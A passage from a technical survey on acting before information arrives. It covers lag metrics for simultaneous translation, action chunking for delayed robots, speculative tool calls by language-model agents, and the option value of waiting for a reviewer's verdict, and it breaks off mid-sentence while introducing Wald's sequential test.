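A translation model can also learn from examples of what was safe to write early. *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (Hoang, Axelrod and Post, 2026) creates these examples by having a language model translate every beginning of a sentence as well as the whole. The German for "Does he playfully tease you?" is "Neckt er dich spielerisch?" Given only "Does he", the language model produces "Tut er das", which shares no opening words with the full translation, so the translation model should write nothing yet. Given "Does he playfully tease", the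 language model produces "Neckt er", which matches. The translation model is trained on each beginning paired with the longest opening that has matched so far.

At run time, the model compares the probability of its best next word with the probability of stopping. It writes the word if the difference exceeds a threshold, which the user can raise for a longer lag. Hoang and colleagues averaged the best quality available across a range of lags, measured by COMET multiplied by 100. The original model's average for translation into German was 47.9 with wait-k and 75.0 with the threshold. The better of two trained versions averaged 81.9 with the threshold.

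The training also reduced the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it was right to continue, by 31 to 46 per cent. Training on full sentences alone left this error almost unchanged, which supports the lesson of the 2018 table. However, the calibration test used only 64 sentences per language and determined the right answers using the original model's own drafts.

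Parcollet and colleagues' model can output a wait token instead of a word to request another chunk of audio. Its scores did not change when they added the near-silence. To train it, they matched phrases across languages to work out when each word of a translation first becomes possible. The median English phrase was three words long when matched to Korean and two when matched to French, but one in ten Korean matches needed nine words or more. When they matched single words instead, the model learned to write too early. Making that model wait longer at run time lowered its quality further, so a longer wait does not always make up for bad training.

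The wait tokens add computation, because the system runs the whole language model to produce each one. In Korean, it used 1.55 runs per output token. Adding a small classifier that uses only the model's first layers cut this to 1.16 but raised the lag from 2.3 to 2.4 seconds.

*SimPOTrans* (Tan, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) trains a translation model with reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes the model's better attempts more likely. The model first learns to translate whole recordings. It then receives recordings in two-second chunks and produces eight translations of each recording, writing any amount of text after each chunk. Training favours translations that score above the average of the eight. The reward measures the quality of the finished translation, with penalties for straying far from the speaker's word order and for repeating the previous chunk.

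Tan and colleagues leave speed out of the reward because it conflicts with quality, which can make training unstable. The user sets the lag afterwards by choosing a chunk length between one and five seconds.

### Measuring the lag

To compare these systems, researchers need a number for how far each one trails the speaker. Most use some version of *average lagging*, which Ma and colleagues introduced along with wait-k. Let $r$ be the number of output words per source word, and let $\tau$ be the first output word that the system writes after reading the whole source. Then

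$$AL = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \left( g(t) - \frac{t-1}{r} \right).$$

The subtracted term is the amount of the source that a system keeping perfect pace with the speaker would have covered by then. If source and output have the same length, wait-k has an average lagging of exactly $k$. The sum stops at $\tau$ because the system can output the remaining words immediately.

That cut-off can reward a system that stops translating and waits for the end. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation. A system that follows wait-3 has an average lag of 3. Another system writes the first three words with a lag of 1 each, then waits until the sentence ends to write the other seven. Only the first of those seven counts toward the average, so the second system's average lag is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 7)/4 = 2.5$.

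| | Wait-3 | Stops after three words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words written before the sentence ends | 70% | 30% |
| Average lagging, in words | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| The same average over all ten words | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Average over words written before the end | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Average lagging ranks the second system ahead, even though its words come later overall. In *Better Late Than Never*, Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025) found real systems like this among entries to the yearly translation contest of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). They blame the contest's tests, in which organisers cut the recordings into sentences in advance. At the end of each sentence, the test software triggered the rest of the translation and counted no further delay for it. In live speech, a system first has to detect that the sentence is over, which takes about half a second in their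 example. Across the systems they examined, 41 per cent of words came after the end of the sentence at lags of one to two seconds, and 72 per cent at lags of four to five seconds.

Average lagging can either understate or overstate the delay of a system that stops. It can overstate the delay when the system writes very few words early, because the one late word included in the average can then dominate it. In the most extreme case that Polák and colleagues found, average lagging was 4.9 seconds, although the words written before the end trailed the speaker by only 0.9 seconds.

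Their replacement, YAAL ("Yet Another Average Lagging"), counts only words written before the source ends. They compared it with the measured delay between each output word and the source word it translates. YAAL ranked 98 per cent of 4,900 pairs of systems correctly, against 64 per cent for average lagging. YAAL did better partly because the measured delay also left out every word written after the source ended. When they removed the systems that stop, average lagging ranked 96 per cent of pairs correctly and YAAL 99 per cent.

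YAAL alone would make the stopping system look excellent, with a lag of one word, so Polák and colleagues add a test. They compare the share of words a system writes before the sentence ends with the share expected from its lag, and flag any gap of more than 20 percentage points. With a one-word lag in a ten-word sentence, the stopping system should write about 90 per cent of its words before the end, but it writes 30 per cent. Wait-3 should write 70 per cent, and it does. They also recommend testing on long, uncut recordings, for which they propose a version of YAAL called LongYAAL.

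Lag can be negative because a system wrote words before the speaker reached them, or because it wrote too much. Suppose a system translates a ten-word sentence into twenty words, two for each source word, when the reference translation has ten. The version of the formula for speech takes $r$ from the reference, so by the 19th output word it compares the system with an ideal one that has read 18 words of a ten-word sentence. The average lag is −3.7 words. A corrected version, *length-aware average lagging*, calculates $r$ from the longer of the two translations and gives 0.8.

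Tăsădan and colleagues report an average lag of −311 milliseconds for one of their rules when translating from Spanish to English, and infer that it translates almost one audio chunk ahead of the reference. The figure doesn't establish this, because surplus words or a speaker's uneven pace could also produce it. The rule scored 17.3 BLEU at that setting, compared with 21.2 for their other rule at a lag of up to half a second.

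Even the corrected version assumes that people speak at a constant pace and that both languages use the same word order. *All In Good Time* (Hussein, Albasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a Spanish sentence for which this version makes a system that writes too early look almost four times as fast as one that waits for the words it needs. The paper's own metric, *causality-aware average lagging*, measures each output word's delay from the moment the speaker has said everything that word depends on, and never counts a delay as less than zero.

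### Quality and seconds in 2026

Hussein and colleagues apply the same idea to the policy itself. In their training data, each piece of the translation comes just after the last source word it needs. They compared the resulting adaptive policy, which takes in an average of 1.5 seconds of speech at a time, with a fixed policy of two-second chunks, translating only into English.

| Source language and policy | BLEU | Length-aware lag (s) | Causality-aware lag (s) |
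|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, adaptive | 27.8 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Spanish, fixed | 26.7 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| German, adaptive | 34.6 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| German, fixed | 33.4 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| French, adaptive | 32.8 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| French, fixed | 32.7 | 1.20 | 0.91 |

The adaptive policy does at least as well on every measure. However, the causality-aware metric may favour it, because Hussein and colleagues derived the metric and the policy from the same matching of words. On the length-aware metric, the adaptive policy is only 0.02 seconds faster in Spanish and 0.06 seconds faster in German, so its advantage in those languages is mostly in quality. In French, it saves 0.2 seconds at the same quality.

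They also tried writing each piece as early as the word matching allowed, after an average of 0.4 seconds of speech. Quality in Spanish fell to 12.1 BLEU, compared with 24.0 at 0.9 seconds, even though the system had in theory heard everything it needed. Hussein and colleagues suggest that the language model benefits from the extra context. If so, it is better to wait past the earliest moment at which a correct output is possible.

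At a lag of one to two seconds, Parcollet and colleagues' model nearly matches the quality of full-recording translation for both French and Korean. Tan and colleagues used recordings of scientific talks to compare their model with 2026 IWSLT contest entries in the category for lags of up to two seconds. For translation into German, their model scored 0.87 for quality at a lag of 1.6 seconds. NVIDIA's NeMo scored 0.93 at 2.0 seconds, but it also had access to the papers behind the talks. The other three entries scored between 0.77 and 0.85 at 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. Those three and Tan and colleagues' model are too close in lag to rank reliably, since Polák and colleagues found that two systems must differ by about 0.26 seconds on the lag measure LongYAAL to be ranked correctly nine times in ten.

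Tan and colleagues also used the quality score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to score well on that metric without translating better. On a second set of talks, an independent metric also favoured their model over three rival systems they had rebuilt with the same data, but their model's BLEU score was substantially lower. They say this is because the model keeps closer to the speaker's word order, so its wording differs from the reference translations. In one Chinese example, BLEU fell from 54.2 to 30.8 while the core meaning stayed the same. A system that acts early may therefore give a different but acceptable answer, and a comparison with the answer from complete input will count some of these differences as errors.

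Tan and colleagues' figures for lag leave out computing time, which can add considerably to the delay the listener experiences. One system that Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues built around a 27-billion-parameter language model had a lag of 2.84 seconds without computing time and 4.21 seconds with it. Storing the model's parameters in 4-bit form reduced the lag with computing time to 3.46 seconds.

Listeners may not want the shortest possible lag. In the 2025 contest, the system from Iranzo-Sánchez's group was much faster than the winner but translated less well, and human evaluators clearly preferred the slower system. The group therefore chose strict local agreement for its main 2026 translation system, despite the longer lag.

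### Output that may still change

Most of these systems can only add words. Hoang and colleagues call this *streaming* and distinguish it from *re-translation*, where the system may rewrite what it has already shown. Because streaming output is final, an early mistake limits everything that follows. Once a system has output "Tut er das" for "Does he", it can no longer write "Neckt er dich spielerisch?" and must continue the sentence it has started.

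A premature commitment can also stop a system altogether. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues found that their translator occasionally wrote a full stop too early. The model then treated the sentence as finished and wrote nothing more, even though the speaker went on. Letting the system rewrite its last two tokens (words or parts of words) when it detected the problem eliminated the failure, with minimal visible changes.

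They used revision more heavily to enter the contest's low-latency category. None of their configurations with final output had a lag under two seconds, so they also displayed the part of the newest draft that local agreement had not yet confirmed, except for its last two tokens, and let the next draft overwrite it. This reduced the lag enough to qualify.

The drawback is flicker, which researchers measure by dividing the number of displayed words that the system later withdraws by the length of the final translation. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a score below 0.2, or fewer than one withdrawn word for every five in the final text, counts as few revisions. Holding back more of the draft reduces flicker but increases the lag, and they settled on holding back two tokens as the best compromise across languages.

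A revisable system's lower lag measures when words first appear, which may be well before a reader can rely on them. Strict agreement doesn't confirm those words any sooner than before. Polák and colleagues compare only systems that cannot revise, so their results don't show how to weigh a fast draft against a slower final text.

Whether a system can revise its translation also depends on the medium. A subtitle can change on the screen, but Hussein and colleagues' system speaks its translations aloud, so a listener has already heard the wrong word by the time a better one is available. Even with subtitles, a correction comes too late if the reader has already acted on the earlier version.

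## Acting on predicted observations, with and without rollback

A simultaneous translator may guess a verb before the speaker says it, but it has heard everything said so far. A refund agent that acts before its order lookup returns has less information, because it doesn't know the result of its own last step. A robot arm that keeps moving while a computer processes the last camera image has the same problem. The shop can hold the refund in a queue for a few seconds and cancel it if the agent guessed wrong, but the robot can't undo a movement.

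### Moving on an old image

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn a camera image and an instruction into motor commands. These networks are much slower than the motors. The robots in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) need a command every 20 milliseconds, but the paper cites a seven-billion-parameter model that took at least 321 milliseconds to respond, even after its developers had optimised it for speed. Models therefore usually output a block of future commands, or *action chunk*, each time they run. In the paper's tests on real robots, a chunk held 50 commands, or one second of movement. A robot typically executes about half of a chunk, then switches to a new one based on a newer image.

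A robot that executes more of each chunk of commands moves more smoothly but reacts more slowly, since the commands can't account for anything that happens after the image they were computed from. A robot that switches chunks often can react sooner, but its movements may be jerky because successive chunks can follow different plans. For example, one chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the next might take it underneath. Either path works, but a robot that switches partway has to jerk its arm from one to the other, and if it averages the two, it may hit the obstacle.

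The time the model needs makes this harder. If it takes $\delta$ seconds to produce a chunk and the robot needs a command every $\Delta t$ seconds, the *inference delay* is

$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor$$

steps. At 20 milliseconds a command, a computation of 120 milliseconds gives a delay of six steps. The robot can stand still for those six steps or carry on with the old chunk. If it stands still, its next movement follows from a recent image, but it halts between chunks. If it carries on, as *FutureRTC* (2026) points out, each new chunk starts $d$ steps after the image behind it. Jumps between chunks occur either way, but *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that they get worse when the robot keeps moving.

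Black and colleagues' method, *real-time chunking*, computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, and makes the two fit together. In their example, a chunk has 16 commands and the delay is four steps, so the robot will execute four more commands from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method fixes those four as the start of the new chunk and generates the rest to match, as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The old chunk also contains the next seven commands, but the model may change them in light of the new image. Their weight in generating the new chunk falls from 0.71 for the first to 0.01 for the last. The final five commands are new. Since delays vary, the method assumes the longest recent delay.

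The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and striking a match to light a candle. Over 480 runs, they compared it with pausing between chunks and with two versions of averaging, and they added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. The added delay did not reduce the rate at which real-time chunking completed tasks. The pausing robot slowed down in proportion to the delay, and both averaging methods made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking also had a much higher final score on the candle task, the only one in which the robot couldn't retry after a mistake.

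A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, which *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time robots has often overlooked. Suppose a cup slips just after the camera takes an image. If the robot starts a new computation every $s$ steps, it takes its next image $s$ steps later and needs $d$ more steps to act on it. With $s = 25$ and $d = 6$, the reaction takes 31 steps, or 0.62 seconds. A robot that pauses to compute waits through two computations, so its reaction takes 37 steps, or 0.74 seconds. Starting computations more often shortens the reaction. In Black and colleagues' simulations, real-time chunking always did better with a smaller $s$, because frequent switches no longer made the robot jerk.

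*X-World* (2026) describes a robot controller that keeps its commands in a queue. When the queue shrinks to a set length, the model takes the current image, treats the commands still in the queue as fixed, and computes the next ones. The system is in effect committed to the queued commands before the arm carries them out, and short of an emergency stop, a new image can change only the commands after them.

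### Keeping track of what is already under way

The theory of decisions under delay explains why the model needs the fixed commands as well as the image. Suppose an agent sees the state of the world $d$ steps late. It knows the old state $s_{t-d}$ and every action it has taken since, so it can treat the combination

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1})$$

as its current state. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, whose three types of delay came up earlier, use this to turn a problem with delayed observations into an ordinary one without delay. Nothing else in the agent's history improves its prediction of the present.

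The drawback is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay. With $|S|$ states of the world and $|A|$ possible actions, there are $|S| \times |A|^d$ combinations. If the agent has ten possible actions, a delay of six steps multiplies the number of states by a million, and a delay of 16 steps multiplies it by $10^{16}$. A planner that works out the best action for each state separately can't handle that many. Real-time chunking avoids listing them by giving a neural network the latest image and the fixed commands, which together serve as $x_t$.

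If every movement had exactly its intended effect, the robot could calculate the current state from the old image and the commands sent since, and the delay would only require some extra computing. The delay causes problems when something else happens after the image is taken, such as the cup slipping. The robot then makes up to $d$ more movements as if the cup had not slipped.

### Guessing the next step

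Unlike robots, software agents can often carry out a step in a copy of their environment and discard the copy if the step was wrong. Processors have long used this approach, executing instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them and cancelling the work if it doesn't. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models. A fast *speculator* guesses what will come next, and a slow *actor* makes the final decision about what the agent does. The actor can be a large model, an outside program or a person.

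Take the shop's agent at the moment when it has to choose its next action:

1. The slow model starts to reason about which tool to call.
2. Meanwhile, the fast model guesses that the call will be a lookup of order 5512.
3. The system runs this lookup straight away and keeps the result to itself.
4. The slow model finishes and names its choice.
5. If the choice matches the guess, including the order number, the agent uses the stored result. If not, the system discards the result and makes the call that the slow model chose.

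*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guessing the next action from guessing a tool's result. In the second case, the order lookup is already running, the fast model guesses that it will show a delivery three days ago, and the slow model starts reasoning from that guess. A system can also guess the result and then the action that will follow it.

Guesses are often right because agents' work is repetitive. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed 30 retail tasks, and in every one the lookup of a customer's profile was followed by a lookup of their orders. Li and colleagues use such patterns by giving the fast model a memory of past tasks. It contains statistics on which action follows which, similar past episodes, and a list of the model's own repeated mistakes. This raised the share of correct guesses from 16 to 40 per cent in a simulated household,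 but only from 13 to 20 per cent in customer service.

### What a correct guess saves

Suppose the slow model takes $M = 4$ seconds to choose an action, the fast model takes $G = 1$ second to guess it, and the tool takes $L = 2$ seconds to run. Without guessing, a step takes six seconds. With guessing, the tool starts at second 1 and finishes at second 3. If the guess was right, the result is waiting when the slow model finishes at second 4, and the agent has saved two seconds. If the guess was wrong, the right call starts at second 4 and the step takes six seconds as before. A correct guess saves

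$$\min(L,\ M - G) = \min(2,\ 4 - 1) = 2 \text{ seconds,}$$

and if half the guesses are right, the average step takes five seconds instead of six.

With a tool that takes ten seconds, the same guesser saves at most three seconds, because the tool can't start before second 1 and the model would have started it at second 4. If half the guesses are right, the average step falls from 14 seconds to 12.5. Guessing the tool's result is better here, because the slow model can do its next four seconds of reasoning while the tool is still running. If half of those guesses are right, the average falls to 12 seconds. What to guess therefore depends on how the agent's time is split between the model and its tools.

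Measured time savings are often smaller than the share of correct guesses suggests. When Li and colleagues ran their system live on questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia, 40 per cent of its guesses were right and each correct guess saved almost four seconds. But the system made guesses at only about two steps per question, and the total running time fell by 5 per cent.

In Ye and colleagues' chess test, GPT-5 with little reasoning guessed the moves of GPT-5 with extensive reasoning, so that the waiting player could begin analysing its reply. With three guesses per move, one of them was right 54.7 per cent of the time, and the games took 19.5 per cent less time. In this design, the system doesn't guess again during a step that it has already started early, so speculation can shorten at most every other step. If $p$ is the hit rate and the slow and fast models take $a$ and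 $b$ seconds on average, with random variation, the expected share of time saved over a long task is

$$\frac{p}{1+p} \cdot \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Even an instant guesser that was always right would therefore save only half the time. At the hit rate in the chess test, the limit is about 35 per cent. The actual saving in the games was smaller because guessing took time and some correct guesses led to positions that needed little analysis anyway.

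### A good guesser has to be fast

A larger model predicts actions more accurately but takes longer. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this trade-off by training a very small, 0.6-billion-parameter model on the past actions of the 32-billion-parameter model it has to predict. Training raised the rate at which the two models agreed from 2–25 per cent to 64–75 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The small model proposes two or three actions in a row and runs any tools they call in a copy of the environment. The large model then checks all the proposals at the same time. The system keeps the proposals up to the first mismatch, where it uses the large model's choice instead.

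Agents completed tasks 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast with this guesser, across four benchmarks and two large models. Xu and colleagues also had the large model guess its own actions with its reasoning switched off. On two planning benchmarks, these guesses were about as accurate as the small model's or better, but each took three to four times as long. Agents were only 1.13 to 1.16 times as fast with them, compared with 1.37 to 1.51 times with the small model. On benchmarks other than the one it was trained on, however, the small model's guesses agreed with the large model's actions only 1 to 30 per cent of the time.

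LEAP saves time on the large model's reasoning but not on tool calls, and it has to wait for each guessed tool call to finish before it can guess the next action. In a simulated telecoms help desk, adding five seconds to every tool call cut the speed-up from 1.58× to 1.20×.

*AOSPEC*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), mainly targets tools. In their recordings of agents using a command line, 17 per cent of tool calls lasted a second or more, and these accounted for 97 per cent of tool time. A system that predicted only those calls correctly would save almost all the tool time despite its low hit rate. Their system therefore ranks possible tool results by probability multiplied by expected running time. This hid 60.5 seconds of tool time per task, compared with 47.6 seconds when ranking by probability alone.

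### Guessing further ahead

An agent can save more time by guessing several steps ahead, but usually every guess has to be right. In Chen and colleagues' data, the next action was predictable 20.9 per cent of the time, the next three actions 2.4 per cent, and the next five 1.2 per cent.

They predict the slow call directly, without predicting the steps before it. A programming agent may read a few files and then run a long series of tests. Reading doesn't change the files, so the system can start the tests in a copy of the environment without knowing which files the agent will read. When the agent asks for the tests, the system accepts the early result only if the command is identical and the copy started from the same version of the files that the agent has now. If the agent has edited any files since then, the system has to run the tests again.

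Combining this with guessed tool results reduced running time by 11.8 per cent for a model that writes a token every 20 milliseconds, and by 32.5 per cent for one that takes a millisecond per token. Faster models gain more because they spend a larger share of their time waiting for tools. Chen and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying recorded tasks, so the figures don't measure live performance.

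The best number of steps to guess also changes during a task. In *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning*, Guan, Lan and colleagues (2025) counted how many steps a fast model could guess before its first mistake. On average over 312 tasks, this number ranged from 1.6 to 3.5 within a single task. A system that always guesses two steps ahead will therefore sometimes stop too soon and sometimes waste work. Guan and colleagues trained a small model to predict, during the task, when the guesses are about to go wrong. Using it cut total cost by 30 per cent compared with the fastest existing method, at about the same speed.

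### The bill for wrong guesses

| System and test | Correct guesses | Time saved | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, chess | 55% with three guesses | 19.5% | slow model analyses up to three guessed positions |
| Li and colleagues, Wikipedia questions | 40% | 5% | guesses, plus a wasted slow-model call after each miss |
| Chen and colleagues, command-line tasks | 11% of actions with one guess, 24% with 32 | 12–33%, in replay | up to five continuations and eight copies of the environment |
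| Xu and colleagues, four benchmarks | 64–75% on stored examples | 9–39% | 16% more output tokens in one benchmark |

The savings are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in how they split time between the model and tools. All four systems do work that they later discard.

A wrong guess about the next tool call wastes only the fast model's guess and one tool call, but a wrong guess about a tool's result also wastes the slow model's reasoning from that result. Li and colleagues argue that guessing is worthwhile when more than about 5 per cent of guesses are right, since the fast model costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as the slow one. Their argument omits the wasted slow-model calls, although their cost formula includes them. If 20 per cent of guesses are right, the agent makes an average of 0.8 extra slow-model calls at each step where it guesses a result.

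The chess system can cost even more. Under Ye and colleagues' formula, making three different guesses per move with a hit rate of 55 per cent costs about 2.6 times as much as ordinary play, even if the guesses are instant. Ye and colleagues reduced the extra cost by pursuing only guesses that a separate predictor rated as more likely right than wrong. This used fewer extra tokens than always pursuing one guess, and saved more time.

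### Holding effects back

Discarding a wrong guess is harmless only if the guessed step hasn't affected anything outside the copy it ran in. Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that an early call that turns out to be wrong has either no externally visible effects or effects the system can roll back. Li and colleagues start an action early only if it belongs to a fixed list of read-only types. Chen and colleagues allow actions that change files, because each runs in its own copy of the file system. The system adopts the copy if the guess was right and deletes it otherwise. An action whose effects the system can't isolate has to wait until the slow model has chosen it.

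Databases have followed this rule for decades. A bank's database can undo a half-finished withdrawal after a crash, but it can't take back cash that a customer has already received, so the cash machine must wait until the database has permanently recorded the withdrawal. Some operating systems similarly let a program keep computing on the assumption that a slow operation will succeed, but hold back anything it sends to a screen, a printer or the network until the operation has finished. If a second program reads a file that the first wrote before the operation finished, the second program's output has to wait too. Ye and colleagues cite a 2008 system by Nightingale and colleagues that lets programs keep running while their security checks are still in progress.

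The arrangement also works when the agent is waiting for a person's decision. An agent can guess that the reviewer will approve the kettle refund, then draft the confirmation email and prepare to close the ticket, all in a copy. It must not send the money or the email until the approval arrives. This saves time if the reviewer approves and wastes only computation otherwise.

Ye and colleagues go further than the database rule by counting a wrong action as reversible if the system can repair it afterwards, for example with a refund or a replacement. This is risky because an order placed on a wrong guess may already have reached a supplier, in which case it fails Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for an exact undo.

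They also tested guesses that take effect immediately. A fast model adjusted a scheduling setting in the Linux operating system every second, and a slow model replaced the fast model's choice every 10 to 15 seconds. While the system was recovering from a bad setting, 95 per cent of requests were answered within 38 milliseconds with both models, and within 54 milliseconds with the slow model alone. Replacing a setting can't undo delays that have already happened, but here a bad guess did little harm and waiting was worse. The slow model was still necessary because the fast model on its own settled on a poorer setting.

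### What "lossless" means

Ye, Li, Chen, Guan and their colleagues all describe their main methods as lossless, meaning that the agent does what the slow model would have done alone. The result can still be wrong. In LEAP's main test on the telecoms help desk, the large model working alone completed 22 of 40 tasks. A perfectly lossless system would finish sooner, but it would complete the same 22 tasks and fail the other 18 in the same way.

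Xu and colleagues also show that the promise is hard to keep for a whole task. They guarantee only that each action the agent takes is one the large model chose in that situation. But the large model checks several proposals at once, and its rounding varies slightly with the requests it processes together. In a long chain of reasoning, a tiny difference can change a word, then a decision, and then the rest of the task. When they ran the large model alone, its decisions were identical every time. With guessing, 83 to 96 per cent of planning tasks still followed the same course, but most tasks with tools did not.

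Guessing had little measurable effect on success. In 16 comparisons on the two benchmarks with tools, the agent completed more tasks with guessing in eight, fewer in five and the same number in three. The difference was never more than three tasks. The agent did worse with guessing in a preliminary test of ten tasks, each run twice. It completed 14 of the 20 runs without guessing, 9 with one guess per round and 13 with two. Large losses seem unlikely, but these tests are too small to rule out modest ones.

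An early result can also be out of date. In the worked case, the lookup finishes at second 3, but without guessing it would have started at second 4. If a colleague issues the refund in between, the agent's early lookup won't show it, while the slower agent's lookup would have. Chen and colleagues' check on the starting version catches changes to files but doesn't cover inputs from outside the file system, such as a price on a website.

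Finally, a correct guess shows only that a fast model and a slow one agree. If both have misread the refund policy, they will agree on the wrong refund. No reviewer has checked the step, so it still counts towards the agent's lead over the reviewer. That lead also grows faster if the agent takes five seconds a step instead of six while the reviewer works at the same pace.

### Read-only calls can have effects

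A call meant only to read information can have effects that remain after the agent discards the result, although Li and colleagues' list relies on such calls being safe to make on a guess. Whoever receives a query learns what the agent is looking for. If the fast model wrongly guesses that the agent will search the web for a customer's name and medical condition, the search company still has the query after the agent discards the results. Some websites also cancel a subscription or confirm a booking when someone opens a link.

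Reads can leak information even after a processor discards their results. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which exploit instructions that a processor executes on a wrong guess. The processor cancels the results, but the reads leave traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can work out secrets from those traces by timing later reads.

Reads can also use up a limited resource. In the worked case, the agent made ten tool calls a minute without guessing. With guessing, it completes 12 steps a minute and makes an extra call at every second step, for a total of 18 calls a minute. Ye and colleagues say that many outside services can handle such extra calls "under modest traffic". But a shop with hundreds of agents might exceed a supplier's limit, and the supplier might then refuse a call that an agent needs.

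Many organisations also record who views which files. If a hospital's agent opens the wrong patient's file on a guess, the view stays in the access log even after the agent's copy is deleted. Some lenders' credit checks stay on a person's record and can affect later applications, so a credit check should wait until the slow model has issued the request. A lookup in the shop's own order table can safely run on a guess, as long as the customer is entitled to see that order.

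## When waiting for a verdict is worth its cost

Posting a parcel or sending money is riskier than looking something up, so an agent first has to decide whether to trust its own judgement or wait for a reviewer's. The argument for waiting has four premises: the reviewer will give a verdict, the verdict will contain information the agent lacks, the agent will still be able to change course when the verdict arrives, and the information will be worth the delay.

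Together they give the rule that an agent should wait if and only if the expected gain from deciding after the verdict, rather than now, exceeds the loss from delay.

### The price of a verdict

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the shop's agent could post a replacement immediately. If the claim is honest, the replacement is worth $10 to the shop in future orders. If it is false, the shop loses $20. The agent puts the chance of an honest claim at 0.7, and a refusal neither gains nor loses anything. Posting the lamp now is worth an average of

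$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1 \text{ dollar.}$$

A reviewer who always recognises a false claim would stop the bad parcels and let the good ones go. This review is worth 0.7 × 10 = $7, minus the cost of the delay, so the agent should wait if the delay costs less than $6. That limit is the 0.3 chance of a false claim multiplied by the $20 loss, as in Bernanke's rule.

Now suppose the reviewer misses a fifth of false claims and blocks a tenth of honest ones. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is good, $G$ the gain if it is, $B$ the loss if it isn't, $m$ the share of bad actions the reviewer misses and $f$ the share of good ones the reviewer blocks. The limit on the cost of delay becomes

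$$(1-p)(1-m)B - pfG = 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 20 - 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 4.1.$$

The first term is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the second is the business the shop loses through wrongful refusals.

The limit falls much further if the shop can recall a parcel from the courier. With a perfect reviewer and a total cost of $2 per bad parcel, posting first and checking afterwards is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = $6.40, against $7 for checking first, so the agent should wait only if the delay costs less than $0.60. The shop still needs the verdict to know which parcels to recall.

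The limit also depends on how sure the agent is. If a claim has a 0.95 chance of being honest, a perfect verdict is worth only 0.05 × 20 = $1. The verdict's value peaks at $6.67 when the chance is two thirds, the point at which posting and refusing are equally good. Below two thirds, the agent would refuse without a verdict, so a verdict adds value only when the claim is honest.

These figures assume that the reviewer answers. If there is only a one-half chance of an answer, the limit for a perfect verdict is $3 if the agent posts the lamp on its own judgement when no answer comes, and $2.50 if it drops the claim. The system's designer therefore has to decide which the agent should do.

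### Keeping the option open

Other economists had developed this reasoning for decisions about land before Bernanke and Pindyck applied it to investment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) described what economists now call *option value* or *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that a planner gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

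Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest model. A planner can develop a tract of land now, develop it later or preserve it. Development is permanent, and the planner learns its true costs and benefits, $\theta$, at the start of the second period. Let $B_2(1, \theta)$ be the second-period benefit if the land is developed by then and $B_2(0, \theta)$ the benefit if it isn't. The option value is

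$$E\left[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\ B_2(1,\theta)\}\right] - \max\left\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\ E[B_2(1,\theta)]\right\}.$$

In the first term, the planner learns $\theta$ and then picks the better use, while in the second it picks the use that looks better on average and sticks with it. The difference can't be negative, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. With the lamp's figures, the terms are 7 and 1, so the option value is 6.

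That $6 leaves out the cost of waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two option values that Fisher argues are formally equivalent. The first, which is $6 for the lamp, is the value of learning, given that the planner has preserved the land. The second, which Dixit and Pindyck use for investment, is the net value of preserving the land, given that the planner will learn. If the delay costs $4, the second value is $2 for the lamp, and this is the figure an agent needs when it decides whether to wait.

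Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original result assumes information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. A reviewer's verdict on a claim fits this assumption, because the reviewer can study the photographs before the parcel leaves. But the shop can learn how customers react to a new checkout page only by showing it to them, so an agent that holds the page back learns nothing by waiting.

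The result is less general when the choice is how much to do instead of whether to do it, because doing less now and more later is not always the best response to the prospect of learning. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised. That case holds if information is worth more to a more flexible decision-maker, but it fails if the decision-maker is very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

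### When one verdict is not enough

An agent that doubts a verdict can ask for another, but it needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s, called the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each verdict, the agent divides the probability of seeing all the evidence so far if the action is good by the probability of seeing it if the action is bad. It stops asking when this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one.

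The error-prone reviewer approves 90 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones, so each approval multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Each rejection multiplies it by 0.1/0.8, which is the same as dividing it by 8. Suppose the shop will accept letting through 2 per cent of bad actions and blocking 5 per cent of good ones. Wald's approximate limits are

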